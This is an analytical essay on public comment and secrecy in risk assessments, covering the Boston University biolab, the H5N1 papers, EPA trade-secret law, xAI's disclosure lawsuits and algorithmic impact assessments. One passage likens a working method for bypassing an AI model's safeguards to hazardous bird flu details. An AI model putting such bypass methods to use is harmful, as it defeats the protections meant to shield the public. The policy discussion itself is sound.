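The developer was a partnership that included the university's trustees. Its draft report of September 2003 covered wind, shadows and solar glare but not the research planned for the laboratory, according to Justice Spina's opinion in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007). A neighborhood group, Alternatives for Community & Environment, complained that the developer never explained in the draft that the project included a level 4 laboratory, and asked it to consider less crowded locations. The Secretary told the developer to answer the group's letter and to analyze a "worst case"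 accident.

For the final report, a consultant imagined that someone dropped a container of dried anthrax, releasing ten billion spores, and that every containment system then failed. The consultant calculated that the most exposed person outside would inhale 0.0024 of a spore, and that the risk to the public was therefore practically zero.

Commenters pointed out that anthrax does not spread from person to person, and argued that a worst case for a laboratory in a crowded neighborhood should involve a germ that does. They could make this objection only because the developer had named the germ it assumed. If the developer had reported only that experts had studied a severe accident and found a negligible risk, readers could not have identified the problem.

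The final report did not analyze other locations either, but the Secretary certified it in November 2004. Residents sued, and a trial judge threw out the certification in 2006. The state's highest court agreed in December 2007 that the Secretary's decision was "arbitrary and capricious."

The defendants had argued that the law covered only likely harms and that an escape was very unlikely. Spina replied that the legal test was whether an escape would be likely to cause damage, even if the chance of an escape was remote. Justice Cordy agreed with the result but warned against reading the decision too broadly. In his view, state law does not generally require worst-case studies, and the Secretary's mistake was to ask for two studies and then approve a report that lacked them.

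Commenters did not know that three researchers at another of the university's laboratories had fallen ill with tularemia, a bacterial disease, while working with the bacteria that cause it. The state laboratory confirmed the infection on November 12, 2004, three days before the Secretary certified the report, but the developer did not tell her until February. She found no evidence that it had concealed anything and did not reopen the review. The illnesses did not threaten the public, but they were relevant to the debate about how reliably the university could contain germs.

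### The federal assessments

NIH had also prepared an impact statement under NEPA, in which it called the risk to the community negligible. After residents and public interest groups sued in 2006, a federal judge asked for more analysis, and NIH produced a draft supplementary assessment in 2007. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to have a panel of experts review the draft.

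The panel asked NIH in writing why the draft did not cover deliberate release, an analysis the panel said the state had requested. NIH's *Technical Clarification Responses to Questions* said that Massachusetts had made no such request to NIH and could submit comments "in the same manner as any member of the public." The panel also asked how NIH defined a worst-case scenario. NIH answered that it had not tried to define the term in the draft and that the question therefore went beyond technical clarification.

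In November 2007 the panel called the draft "not sound and credible." It found that NIH had not properly developed worst-case scenarios and had not provided the information needed to compare the Boston site with the alternatives. Stephen Smith's *US review of BU biolab inadequate, panel finds* (2007) quotes Gary Smith, an epidemiologist on the panel, who said the draft would have failed if NIH had submitted it to a medical journal.

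NIH started again in March 2008 by appointing outside experts, who held public meetings in Boston and asked residents which germs and accidents they wanted the new assessment to cover. Asking for comment this early is useful when some findings will later be secret, because people can suggest what to study without seeing any results.

NIH also brought the National Research Council panel back to review the work at several stages. In 2010 the panel said it could not endorse the early analyses. By late 2011 it had a 1,700-page draft, which it considered a "substantial improvement," but it still disputed some of the numbers. It thought NIH underestimated how often workers would fail to report needle injuries and how often breathing equipment would fail. It questioned NIH's estimate for a catastrophic earthquake, pointing out that Virginia had just had a strong earthquake where experts thought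 one highly unlikely. It also objected to the false precision of figures such as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷.

The final assessment came out in July 2012 and ran to 2,717 pages. NIH's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment for the Boston University National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories* (2012), a summary for general readers, explains that the authors examined 13 germs and about 300 events that could lead to an escape, and compared the South End with a suburban and a rural site. They estimated that an earthquake strong enough to destroy the building might happen once in 10,000 to 1 million years. For 12 of the 13 germs, they expected such an earthquake to infect a member of the public less than once in 10 million years.

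NIH rejected some of the panel's criticism. It kept its range for the earthquake, and it still estimated that an undetected, unreported needle injury would expose a worker only once in 100 to 10,000 years. But it published both figures, so a skeptical reader could substitute a higher number and consider how much the conclusion would change.

### The chapter NIH withheld

NIH withheld most of its threat assessment, which considered how someone might deliberately expose workers or the public to the germs. The public version described the method and summarized the findings. NIH said it had used the full results elsewhere in the assessment and in planning security measures.

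The panel had found the draft of this chapter "frustrating to read" because it ended without conclusions. It asked NIH to say at the beginning that it could not report some results for security reasons. That would not have helped anyone check the results, but readers would have known that NIH had left them out on purpose.

NIH decided what to withhold, citing the sensitivity of the material. Its summary gives no date for releasing what was withheld. People could comment on the method but had little basis for disputing the results. Still, the secrecy affected only one of eleven chapters, and critics had plenty of material to examine in the other ten. The Diablo Canyon review was harder to criticize because the dispute was mainly about the secret attack scenarios.

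### What the delay cost

The university had planned to open the laboratory in 2008. When the state's highest court ruled in December 2007, the building was 70 percent complete, according to *Ruling may stall opening of biolab* (2007). The ruling did not stop construction, but it cast doubt on whether the university would get its permits. Four years later the building was finished, but the level 4 laboratory was still not operating. In a March 2012 letter to the city's health commission, Boston University (2012) confirmed that it would keep genetic engineering work there at biosafety level 2 until it had permission to work at a higher level.

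After the final assessment, Boston University still needed approvals from regulators and the courts. Stephen Burgay, a university vice president, said in the university's *NIH: Biosafety Lab Risks Negligible* that it could now ask for them. So about four years after the planned opening, the university could not yet do the work on vaccines and treatments for dangerous diseases that had justified the building.

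NIH's *Supplemental Record of Decision* (2013) reaffirmed the agency's original decision to fund the laboratory in Boston. NIH had already held a public meeting and a 67-day comment period on the new draft. NIH found no statistically significant difference in risk to the public among the three sites. Some opponents remained unconvinced. *Final risk assessment released for BU biolab* reported that community members and the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, thought the analysis up to that point had neglected particular features of the South End and nearby Roxbury.

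NIH spent years on further study and reached the same decision, which could support the view that public comment mostly causes delay. But the developer and the state could probably have avoided some of the delay by taking the early comments seriously. The state ordered the missing studies of a contagious germ and another site in September 2006, and in late 2007 it expected to receive them by February 2008. The developer could have started that work, which took about a year and a half, when the comments arrived. Opponents might have sued anyway, but they would have had a weaker case.

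### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, began infecting people in 1997. It rarely passes from one person to another, but it is often deadly. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Scientists did not know whether the virus could ever spread easily among people.

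Two groups funded by NIH looked for an answer, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the other by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. Each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a substitute for people in flu studies. Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature*, and Fouchier submitted his to *Science*.

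In the fall of 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review the papers before publication. The board advised the journals to publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. It wanted to tell health officials that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but not to give anyone instructions for making such a virus.

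The board expected that scientists and health officials with a good reason to read the full papers could get them. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, says in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), an NPR report, that the government had led members to believe this was possible. In December officials said they would try to set up a secure system for sharing the papers. By late March they had told the board that legal and security problems made it impossible to share them with only some people.

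### Why the list of approved readers failed

Officials first had to decide who would qualify. The board's test was a "legitimate need to know," which is hard to turn into a list of names. H5N1 had infected people in at least 15 countries, so the list would have had to include health officials and scientists working for many different governments. A longer list would have reached more people who could use the findings but made a leak more likely. KFF's *Two-Day WHO Meeting On Bird Flu To Release Statement* (2012) shows that who might qualify was still undecided in mid-February.

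The system also had to be fast. Officials watching for a pandemic may need information within days, but checking each foreign applicant's identity, employer and security arrangements could easily take longer. The government had not built even a basic version in the roughly three months between its promise and the board's second meeting.

Export-control law restricts the transfer abroad of technology with possible uses in weapons, and it can cover information. Basic research is normally exempt, but Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on the subject, told NPR that the exemption lasts only while researchers share their results openly. When the two groups agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption and could no longer freely discuss the work with colleagues overseas. The board needed US and Dutch export licenses before foreign experts at its March meeting could read the revised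 papers, and those experts had to return their paper copies afterward.

US secrecy policy also had no obvious category for a partly restricted paper. Under a presidential directive, the government leaves basic research open unless the security risk is serious enough to classify it. Classification would have kept the papers from many of the foreign scientists the board wanted to reach. Anyone could also have requested the full papers under FOIA from a federal agency that held them, and the agency would have had to find an applicable exemption to withhold them.

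Other countries also had reasons to object. On December 30, 2011, the WHO expressed concern that the research could undermine an international agreement on pandemic preparedness, according to a list in the National Academies' *Official Statements*. The biosecurity board later worried that redaction would make the United States seem to be withholding information that could protect people elsewhere. That could discourage the cooperation that flu monitoring depends on.

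Most of the experts at a two-day WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012 favored publishing the bird flu papers in full. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the exceptions were Paul Keim, who chaired the US biosecurity board, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the research. The group also extended a pause in the research so experts could look at safety concerns.

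### The second vote

The board met again in a closed session on March 29 and 30. Both groups had revised their papers by then. Members heard from the authors, health officials, journal editors and security experts, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific clarification.

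NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board's own account, gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, and that the findings could help health workers identify dangerous strains and decide which vaccines to stockpile. The minority thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling," meaning that someone could soon misuse it. They also doubted that the world's monitoring systems were good enough to use the findings, and feared that officials might focus on the changes seen in the laboratory and miss different ones in nature.

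In the wider debate, supporters of publishing the bird flu papers said that other scientists needed the details to check the results and build on them. Opponents worried that the papers could help someone who lacked the skill to do the original research, although the Congressional Research Service noted that copying the work would still take considerable expertise. It also said there was no generally accepted way to estimate the probabilities involved.

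The board's change of mind is weaker evidence for openness than it might seem. Imperiale said a big reason for it was the lack of a system for sharing sensitive findings with approved readers, so members seemed to have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Both the majority and the minority still wanted the government to create such a system, because they expected more dangerous papers to follow.

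The vote also shows the limits of restricted-access review. All 18 voting members could read the full papers and question the authors, but they still disagreed about whether one of the papers was dangerous. If the board had said publicly only that "experts have reviewed the risks," outsiders would not have known about the disagreement. Because the board published its vote and the minority's reasons, outsiders had some idea of what was in dispute, though they had no formal chance to comment.

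Dutch export controls delayed Fouchier's paper a little longer. He told NPR in April that he had not sent the revised version to *Science* because the Dutch government had not lifted its restrictions. He and his lawyers believed that the exemption for basic research covered his work. The journals published both papers in full in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

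### Scenarios and instructions

The Boston assessment could be fairly open because most of it described danger in terms of scenarios and probabilities. Publishing an estimate of how often an earthquake might destroy a laboratory lets an engineer or a neighbor argue that the estimate is too low, without helping anyone make a weapon.

The most useful details in the bird flu papers were also the most dangerous. Health officials monitoring wild viruses needed to know which changes were threatening, and someone trying to create a threatening virus would need the same information. Removing those details would have made the papers safer but much less useful. The board could separate out the general conclusion that H5N1 could adapt. That conclusion was valuable, but other scientists could not check it without the methods.

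An assessment of an AI model could contain both kinds of material. A company could publish the types of misuse it considered, how likely it thought each was, and how it made those estimates. Outsiders could then notice a missing scenario, as the commenters in Boston did. A working method for bypassing the model's safeguards would be more like the details in the bird flu papers, because the researchers best able to check it would need the same information as an attacker.

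The board also concluded that the search for these risks should start before a paper is finished. The day before the board's second vote was announced, the government introduced a policy requiring federal agencies to regularly review research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). In May 2024 the White House released a broader policy, due to replace it in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research," meaning certain work that makes germs more harmful or contagious, until the White House had revised or replaced the 2024 policy.

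## Trade secrets in chemical and pesticide safety data

Companies that make pesticides and industrial chemicals have to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information they would rather keep from competitors, including the results of safety tests. These secrets are mostly commercial, unlike the details in the bird flu papers, and US law lets the public see many of the test results. But the Constitution may require the government to pay a company whose secrets it reveals, and AI companies are now taking that question to court.

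### When publishing a secret is a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court decided how that rule applies to trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it needed to register its pesticides, which it could not sell unregistered. In 1978 Congress amended the pesticide law to let EPA disclose most such data to the public and, after the submitter's period of exclusive use, use the data to evaluate competitors' applications. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked both practices.

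Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, agreed that a trade secret can be property and that its owner loses that property once others have the secret. But whether the loss was a taking depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and because the law had changed twice, that depended on the date of submission.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said at the time | Would publication be a taking? |
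|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about disclosing safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | EPA would not disclose data that it and the company agreed were trade secrets | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | EPA could disclose most safety data | No |

For the latest period, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the terms and submitted its data anyway because it wanted to sell pesticides. For the middle period, the government had made an explicit promise and could not break it without paying compensation.

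The justices disagreed about the earliest period. Justice Blackmun thought that a company in a heavily regulated industry should have known the government might one day decide to publish. Justice O'Connor replied that a general criminal law already barred officials from releasing trade secrets without authority, and that the government had in practice kept the data confidential. A company seems to have had little reason to expect anything else. Her objection matters for AI because many developers invested before any law dealt with disclosing model details.

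Even where there was a taking, the Court would not stop EPA from publishing. Monsanto could instead sue for compensation afterwards. The trial judge had also thought that a pesticide's label gave the public all the information it needed, but the Supreme Court left that judgment to Congress and observed that disclosure "can provide an effective check on the decisionmaking processes of EPA."

### Announcing disclosure in advance

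The ruling gives lawmakers a good reason to decide, before companies submit anything, what will be public. If an AI law said from the start that certain test results would be published, a developer that submitted them would have a weak claim to compensation.

However, advance notice may not always be enough. In *Monsanto*, the Court also required the conditions to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and it treated registration as a benefit the company received in exchange for its data. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them if that might reduce health risks. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisins, the Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a case about the sale of hazardous substances and refused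 to treat ordinary selling as a special government benefit. A disclosure law for AI would probably be easier to defend if it focused on information about dangers.

The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) was more favorable to disclosure. Oregon requires drug companies to explain large price increases, and the state may publish a claimed trade secret if the public interest requires it. The court rejected the drug industry's argument that every such publication would be a taking unless the state paid, partly because the industry has a long history of regulation and partly because Oregon's trade secret law has had a public-interest exception since 1987. But by the end of 2023, companies had made more than 10,500 trade secret claims, according to the industry's trade association, and the state had never published any of the information. The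 state's lawyer said it was "possible" that the lawsuit had influenced its decisions not to publish.

The trade association PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations of secrecy. This question overstates the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which held only that some disclosures would not upset such expectations. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its opinion. xAI (2026), Elon Musk's AI company, filed a brief arguing that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning also threatens xAI's secrets.

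xAI has a similar case in California, over a law called AB 2013 that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The duty began in January 2026 but covers systems released since January 2022. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, considers this backward reach harder to defend, because a company cannot now choose not to have released a product. But he doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected a new industry to stay free of disclosure rules. He also warns that such expectations grow stronger as companies come to rely on them, which is a reason for lawmakers to act early.

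A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later. California argues that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

### What the chemical law makes public

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers most industrial chemicals, but not pesticides or drugs. Congress rewrote the act's secrecy rules in 2016. A company still decides first what to claim as confidential, but it must now substantiate most claims with reasons and evidence. It must assert, among other things, that it has protected the information, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that rivals could not easily work it out by examining the product.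 Some information needs no substantiation, including manufacturing processes, customer names and production volumes.

Health and safety studies get much less protection. EPA can generally release a study of a chemical even if the company considers the study a trade secret. The main exception covers details that would reveal the proportions of a mixture or how the company makes the chemical. Congress thus put the public's interest in knowing whether a chemical causes cancer ahead of a competitor's possible gain from reading the study.

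The pesticide law has a similar rule, but the right to see safety data applies only to pesticides EPA has already registered. EPA must invite public comment on a company's application for a new active ingredient, so unless it chooses to publish its analysis earlier, people have to comment before they can read the evidence. An AI law could easily repeat this mistake by promising to publish test results only after a model's release.

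TSCA lets some outsiders see information that is kept secret from the public. A doctor or nurse treating someone exposed to a chemical can learn its identity, as can emergency responders and poison control centers. In an emergency, EPA or the company must provide the information immediately, and any confidentiality agreement can come later. Otherwise, the health professional must first explain the need in writing and sign an agreement. State and local governments can also get access if they protect the information. This access helps people treat patients and enforce the law, but a doctor who learns a chemical's name this way cannot put it in a public comment.

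### How well EPA checks the claims

EPA has 90 days to review a claim that a chemical's identity is secret, once the chemical is on the market. It must also review a representative sample of at least 25% of most other claims. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received between June 2016 and April 2025. ("CBI" stands for confidential business information.) EPA had reached a final decision in 10,693 cases:

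- It approved all the claims it reviewed in 6,483 cases, or 61%.
- It denied all of them in 3,042 cases, or 28%.
- It approved some and denied others in 1,168 cases, or 11%.

Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. EPA rejected at least one claim in about two-fifths of the cases it decided, even though companies knew they might have to justify their claims. Some of these claims may have failed because paperwork was missing, not because the information was harmless to publish. Still, judging by these figures, a regulator that accepts every claim without checking will probably keep a lot of material secret unnecessarily.

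EPA's reviews are slow. It lists 17,364 cases as still under review, but subtracting the finished cases from its total of 25,027 leaves only about 7,500. Even 7,500 is more than two years' worth of cases at the average rate, far more than an agency meeting a 90-day deadline would have waiting. EPA also extended the deadline for a separate review of older chemical identities from February 2024 to February 2026. In 2024, because of computer problems, it sent final decisions for only 254 of 520 chemicals.

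The 2016 amendments also limited most secrecy claims to ten years, and the first claims expired on June 22, 2026, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims* (2026) explains the procedure. EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires. The company must request any extension at least 30 days before expiry, with fresh evidence that it still needs secrecy, and EPA must decide before the claim expires. If the company misses its deadline, EPA may publish the information without another warning.

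Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) estimates that several thousand submissions will be affected through the end of 2027. Many companies will probably let old claims lapse because renewing them takes effort, and this may release more information than EPA's own reviews do. But companies can extend claims for ten years at a time, without limit, and Bergeson & Campbell's *TSCA CBI Re-substantiation* notes that claims exempt from substantiation never expire. A company could therefore keep a manufacturing process secret indefinitely.

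EPA can publish only the studies it has. In December 2024 it issued a rule requiring companies to submit health and safety studies on certain chemicals, but Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that EPA has delayed the submissions until May 2027. In October 2025, however, EPA announced that it had cleared an extensive backlog of company reports about chemicals that might pose substantial risks. According to Bergeson and Hutton, EPA automatically posts the non-confidential versions of these reports online.

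### A wider definition of "confidential"

The Supreme Court made it easier for businesses in general to keep information secret during the same period that Congress was requiring chemical companies to justify their secrecy claims. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores received from food stamps. A grocery trade group objected that FOIA's Exemption 4 protected the figures as confidential commercial information. Since 1974, courts had usually asked whether releasing such information would cause "substantial competitive harm."

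The Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) rejected that test. Information now qualifies if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required the government to show that disclosure would genuinely harm the owner's business. Judges have since disagreed about whether FOIA's separate foreseeable-harm requirement restores part of the old test.

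An agency could therefore make an AI developer's assessment much harder to obtain just by promising to keep it private. But Congress can set a stricter standard for a particular industry, as it did for chemicals. TSCA still requires companies to assert substantial competitive harm, and its rule on health and safety studies applies even to information that would otherwise be confidential.

### Commenting on a masked chemical

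Suppose a company wants to sell a new flame retardant and claims the chemical's identity as a trade secret. EPA publishes a case number and a generic name, such as "substituted aromatic phosphate." The generic name must describe the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable without revealing the secret part. The public can comment under the case number. For example, EPA (2025) accepted comments until December 31 on chemicals it received in September 2025.

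The company has submitted a 90-day study in rats. Animals given 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day developed liver damage, and EPA concludes that those given 30 milligrams were unharmed. It estimates that workers will absorb 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, which is 1/300 of the harmless dose. EPA typically wants a margin of at least 100, so it finds the risk to workers acceptable.

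A toxicologist who reads the published study might notice that some rats in the 30-milligram group also had enlarged livers. If this counts as harm, the study did not find a harmless dose, and EPA would typically want a margin of 1,000. The margin is still 300, so the chemical would fail. The toxicologist can make this argument without knowing what the chemical is. They could also argue that the study used too few animals, ended too soon to detect cancer, or did not test for effects on pregnancy.

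Other objections require knowing which chemical it is. Without the name, outsiders cannot search for earlier research on the chemical, find out whether it has already turned up in rivers, or work out what it becomes when it breaks down. The generic name might indicate a family of similar chemicals, but some of them could be much more toxic than others. The estimate of workers' exposure is also hard to check if the production volume and exact use are secret.

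The toxicologist may doubt that the chemical's identity deserves protection, but EPA does not have to review the confidentiality claim until the chemical is on the market. If EPA then approves the claim, it assigns the chemical a unique identifier. People can then connect public documents about the same substance without learning its name, and see when the claim will expire. This helps them monitor the chemical after its release, but it comes too late for the original decision.

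TSCA does not expressly require EPA to answer each comment on a new chemical. The public has a stronger position when EPA evaluates the risks of a chemical already in use, because EPA must publish a draft and accept comments for at least 30 days before it finishes the evaluation.

### Why AI test results are harder to publish

Competitors can learn from a rat study that a chemical damages the liver, but they learn very little about how to make it. Tests of an AI model can reveal more. If a developer publishes scores from before and after a new kind of training, rivals learn whether the technique is worth copying. They could also use long records of the model's reasoning to train their own models to imitate it. xAI makes a similar argument about training data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's claim that California's law "hands competitors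 a roadmap."

That does not justify withholding everything. As Hattingh points out, a company can say that it filters its data without revealing a clever method of doing so. It could also publish a model's overall score on a test and withhold the transcripts. But outsiders, unlike the toxicologist, could not then look at individual results and argue that the company had misread them.

Chemical companies also use fairly standard tests, so a toxicologist knows roughly what a 90-day rat study involves. AI developers often design their own tests, and publishing a test's questions can spoil it if they end up in a later model's training data. A reader may therefore see a score without knowing what it measures.

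Disclosing safety data should be easier for AI than for pesticides in one respect. Monsanto's competitors could use its safety data to get their own pesticides registered, so Congress gave companies ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients and a right to compensation for some later uses. A developer cannot get a different AI model approved by submitting a rival's test results, so AI companies have less reason to fear this kind of free riding.

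The ten-year limit on secrecy would be far too long for AI, since companies replace their best models much sooner. A law could end protection for most commercial details when the developer withdraws the model, or after a year or two. Following *Monsanto*, the law should set this limit before companies submit their first assessments.

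## Proposals for algorithmic impact statements with a comment period

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, proposed a version of NEPA's impact statement for government software. The proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), focused on systems that help agencies predict crime, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, or rate teachers. The institute wanted the public to be able to criticize such a system before an agency bought it. Trade secrecy was an obstacle, as it was for chemicals, and the institute proposed to address it in the contract of sale.

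### From disclosure to renewal

An agency would start by publishing its own definition of an "automated decision system," which would determine what the public gets to see. A definition broad enough to include spell-checkers would create too much paperwork for the agency, while a narrow one could leave out software that assigns children to schools.

The agency would then describe the purpose, reach, staff rules and timetable of each system it used or wanted to use. Next it would assess each system for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and say how it would deal with them. The assessment would be detailed enough for outside experts to examine, with a plain summary for everyone else. The agency would also publish a plan for letting researchers study the system once it was in use.

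All this would happen before the agency committed to the system, whether or not it acquired the system through normal purchasing. Some systems bypass that process. For example, the data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council.

Anyone could then comment. The agency could take comments on everything at once or in stages, and Reisman and colleagues saw some advantage in settling the definition and the list of systems first. They hoped comments would provide evidence the agency had overlooked, but they did not explicitly require the agency to reply to each one.

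The pressure to take comments seriously would come mainly from the next stage, when members of the public could challenge the agency before an oversight body or in court. They could argue that the agency had failed to disclose a system, overlooked an important harm, or let a vendor claim too much as a trade secret. A successful challenge could stop the agency from using the system. Under NEPA, by contrast, courts cannot stop a project if the agency has met the statute's procedural requirements.

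The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years, with new comment and challenge periods. If little had changed, a short update would be enough.

### What a vendor could keep secret

Reisman and colleagues accepted that some parts of a system have real commercial value, but they thought trade secrecy was unlikely to cover a system's existence, the agency's purpose in acquiring it, or the results of the agency's own assessment. This seems right in most cases. A competitor gains little from learning that a city uses fraud-detection software, and the agency wrote the assessment itself. The agency might still have to redact technical details that the vendor supplied.

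The vendor's own test results are harder to disclose because the vendor owns them. Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to require vendors to waive trade secrecy over information needed for accountability, as a minimum condition of any contract. This information would include tests of how well the system works, checks that it does what it is supposed to do, and evidence that it treats some groups worse than others. Agencies could also ask vendors to waive restrictions that would hinder outside research. An agency would learn of a vendor's refusal before signing a contract.

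Suppose a city wants to buy software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud. The vendor could keep its code secret but would have to release its test results. These might show that the software wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants who filled in the form in English and 6% of those who used a translation. A commenter wouldn't need to see the code to object to that difference or to ask how many translated forms the vendor had tested.

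Researchers would see more than the public. For many systems the agency would have to give them training data or a record of past decisions, though Reisman and colleagues thought researchers could often manage without the source code. The agency would keep a public log of who had access and why, and affected communities could suggest researchers they trusted. The researchers would publish their findings, after a delay if necessary. This is a form of restricted-access review, and the log and the suggestions would make it harder for an agency to choose only friendly reviewers. Reisman and colleagues worried that unpaid researchers would end up doing the government's work, and suggested funding an independent oversight body to support them.

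A waiver would not solve the whole problem, because agencies often know little about the software they use. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 public records requests about six prediction programs to agencies in 23 states. They almost never got the information they considered necessary. Excessive trade secrecy claims were part of the reason, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that governments also needed to create better records. In a similar project at the University of Maryland, students had to explain to some officials what a criminal justice algorithm was. The self-assessment in the AI Now proposal would help, because an agency would have to learn about a system to describe it.

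### The government as a customer

The waiver depends on the government's power as a buyer. A vendor gives up some secrecy in return for a contract, and it can decline if it objects to the terms. This avoids most of the constitutional problem in *Monsanto*, because a company that agrees to disclosure as part of a sale has little basis to claim that the government took its secrets. It also helps with public records requests, because an agency that obtains a waiver has not given the vendor the assurance of privacy that mattered in *Argus Leader*.

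Local governments need this power because they buy much of their technology. According to *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026), none of the cities in its sample developed complex AI systems entirely in-house. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that government AI is opaque as much because of the role of private companies as because of technical complexity.

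But a small city may have to accept a large vendor's standard terms. A national government, or a group of cities buying together, could insist on more disclosure, though the officials negotiating the contract may care more about getting the product.

When a model is sold to the public, an individual customer cannot bargain for the publication of its safety tests, because a company with millions of customers does not need any one of them. A legislature would have to require publication, which again raises the questions about takings.

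Government contracts could still help a little, because agencies buy some of the same general-purpose models as everyone else. If one agency won the right to publish a model's test results, everyone who uses that model could read them. But an agency buying a model to summarize benefit claims would mainly ask for tests of how well it did that, and would have less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

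The proposal also does not address information hazards. A vendor that waives its commercial interest in a test result cannot consent on behalf of the people an attacker might harm.

### The case for confidential reports

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) considers what would happen if the law required private companies to write these assessments. Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, reasons that because only the people building a system have the information and expertise to assess it, any law will leave them a good deal of discretion and need their cooperation. But companies want to make a profit and avoid being sued, and he expects these motives to shape what they write.

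He separates two aims of an impact assessment. The first is to make developers think about harm early, while the system is still easy to change. He doubts that a law would achieve much of this in the short term. The second is to record what developers decided and why, so that others can hold them to account and lawmakers can learn where the problems are. He is more hopeful about the second aim, because even incomplete compliance would produce some useful records.

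Publishing impact assessments may not be the best way to hold private companies accountable. Company lawyers have good reason to remove anything specific from an assessment that plaintiffs, journalists and competitors will read. A sentence like "the team tested for bias and addressed the issues it found" is safe to publish but nearly useless. The company might disclose much more to a regulator that kept the report confidential.

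European data protection law already takes roughly this approach. Organizations must assess risky uses of personal data and consult the authorities about high-risk ones, but Reisman and colleagues pointed out that the assessments do not go to the public. European AI law now also relies on confidential reports.

The main danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to share the outlook of the industry it regulates. A regulator that depends on companies for candid information will not want to antagonize them, and outsiders who cannot read the reports will struggle to notice if it becomes too lenient. Hiring private assessors would not necessarily help. Selbst expects them to depend on the companies for income and to want a reputation for being friendly.

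How vague a public document is probably depends on what the law requires. A company that must run a standard test, such as a 90-day rat study, has to report specific results. A general instruction to discuss a system's effects on society would be much easier to satisfy with platitudes. The requirements for AI assessments are currently closer to a general instruction like this, so vagueness is a more serious worry for them.

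Even when an assessment is confidential, a company that fears a fine has a reason to be vague with the regulator, unless the law limits what the regulator can do with an honest answer. No study seems to have directly compared public and confidential AI assessments to determine which produces better information.

A law could also require both a full report for the regulator and a public version for comment. Bunnell (2021) made a similar proposal for algorithms used by state and local governments, in which an independent Algorithmic Transparency Commission would make the systems more transparent while protecting companies' proprietary information. Commenters would have to trust the commission to ensure that the public version fairly represented the full one.

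### Seattle's surveillance reports

Most US cities have no standard assessment for the algorithms they use, according to *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*. Seattle has required a similar assessment since 2017, but for surveillance technology rather than algorithms in general. A 2013 law followed public concern about police drones and waterfront cameras, but it applied only to equipment. According to the City of Seattle's ordinance (2018), that law was inadequate for newer technologies.

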